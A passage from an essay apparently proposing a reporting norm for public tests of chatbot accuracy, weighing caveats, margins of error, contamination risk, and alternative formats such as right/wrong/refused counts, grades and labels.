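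Few people read method notes, and experiments by Warren and Kokje suggest that even a figure people do see may hardly change how they use an AI. Disclosure can still help, because one reporter, rival or academic who checks the figures can correct them for many others. For instance, anyone can see from NewsGuard's published categories that VOA reported the fail rate as the refusal rate. Since most readers will skip the notes, the four most important items should be in the same sentence as the percentage, where readers can't avoid them and anyone who copies the sentence will probably copy them too.

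A single number can make a trend easier to see. If an advocate has to report right answers, wrong answers and refusals every month, each with a margin, nobody may notice a real decline. The norm allows a tester to lead with one measure, as long as it is the same measure each time. If the method changes, the tester should recalculate the old result by the new method or start a new series. The American polling rules are weaker here than an AI norm should be, since they require a report on a trend to give methodological details only for the newest survey.

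Caveats can also help the companies under test. When Oumi's results came out, Google attacked the questions, the answer key and the AI grader, so a tester who admits to weaknesses in all three can seem to be making Google's case. The best protection is to state how much each weakness could affect the result. A company can use a vague caveat such as "The benchmark may contain errors" to dismiss everything. That is harder to do with "About 3% of the answer key may be wrong, which could account for a third of the errors," because the other two-thirds still need explaining. It also helps to apply the same rules to everybody, so that a company advertising a low hallucination rate would have to explain its questions, its unit and its refusals too. Pieces would have had trouble doing so in a few words. Companies will still quote caveats selectively, but they can do the same with faults that critics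 discover later, which makes the tester look worse.

The objection that reporting rules burden small watchdogs applies more to a long checklist than to a short norm. A charity with two researchers can't easily complete 39 subitems, while OpenAI can assign somebody to do it. But a tester already knows seven of the short norm's nine items when the test ends. The margin of error takes a few minutes to calculate, and a tester without a baseline can say so. Which? published how it had chosen and marked its 40 questions, and AIBuilder Marketplace wrote a clear statement with only 17 answers.

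If a charity publishes all its test questions and model answers, developers may train on them, deliberately or by collecting web pages, and the next round will then overstate progress. Pollsters can publish every question because next month's respondents probably won't have studied them. The problem is worst for small testers because writing new questions is expensive. They could publish a random sample of the questions in full, describe how they chose the rest, and show those to researchers on request. This gives critics less to check, so it should be an exception for tests that somebody plans to repeat.

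### Other ways to report a result

The shortest alternative is to state how many answers were right, wrong and refused. For gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA, that would be "22% right, 26% wrong, 52% refused". Readers can use these three numbers to calculate any measure that a laboratory or leaderboard might lead with, and can decide for themselves how much they mind a refusal. This format works best for questions with one short answer. Audits of long answers need other categories. In the EBU study, 20% of responses had a significant problem with accuracy, another 25% had some other significant issue, such as a missing source, and 55% had none. That sentence is hardly longer than the EBU's own summary and would have made the word "misrepresent" much harder to use. But three numbers can't show that the questions were hard or that the test is a year old, so the rest of the norm still applies.

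A full checklist such as CHART covers almost every question an expert could ask. It is the right standard for a journal article, and probably for a laboratory's system card, because both have space and expert readers. But it does little for a newspaper reader. Long checklists can also hide important omissions, since a study could complete 38 of 39 subitems and leave out the one that explains its result.

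A letter grade or colored label would be easiest to use, because shoppers already know such labels from food and appliances. A grade can also take account of both refusals and serious errors. But someone has to choose the weights and boundaries, and readers can't see those choices in a grade any more than in a percentage. Boundaries also exaggerate small differences. Which? scored AI Overviews at 70, Gemini at 69 and Copilot at 68. A grade that began at 70 would have separated AI Overviews from the other two, although the audit was far too small to rank them. A chatbot may also change before its grade is published, whereas an appliance keeps its energy rating for years.

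A label would be more defensible if it showed only that a tester had published all nine items, without grading the test or the chatbot. The two polling bodies have different rules on how members may advertise their membership. American members may put the initiative's logo in their promotional materials. British members must mention their membership when they publish poll details, but may not present it as a mark of quality. The British restriction seems wise, because many readers would take any badge on a study to mean that its result is correct.

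Finally, a tester could leave out the overall figure. This suits small tests on very different subjects, where an average would be a poor guide to performance on any one of them. Full Fact did this in the first report of its daily benchmark and called the picture "mixed". The trade site Disrupts nevertheless announced that chatbots "fail civic fact tests". One example is weak evidence, but it suggests that headline writers who aren't given a number will supply a verdict, which is harder to check than a percentage. Full Fact could have reported how many of its 22 questions each chatbot answered correctly every time, sometimes and never. Those counts would have fitted in a sentence and still shown that the results were mixed.
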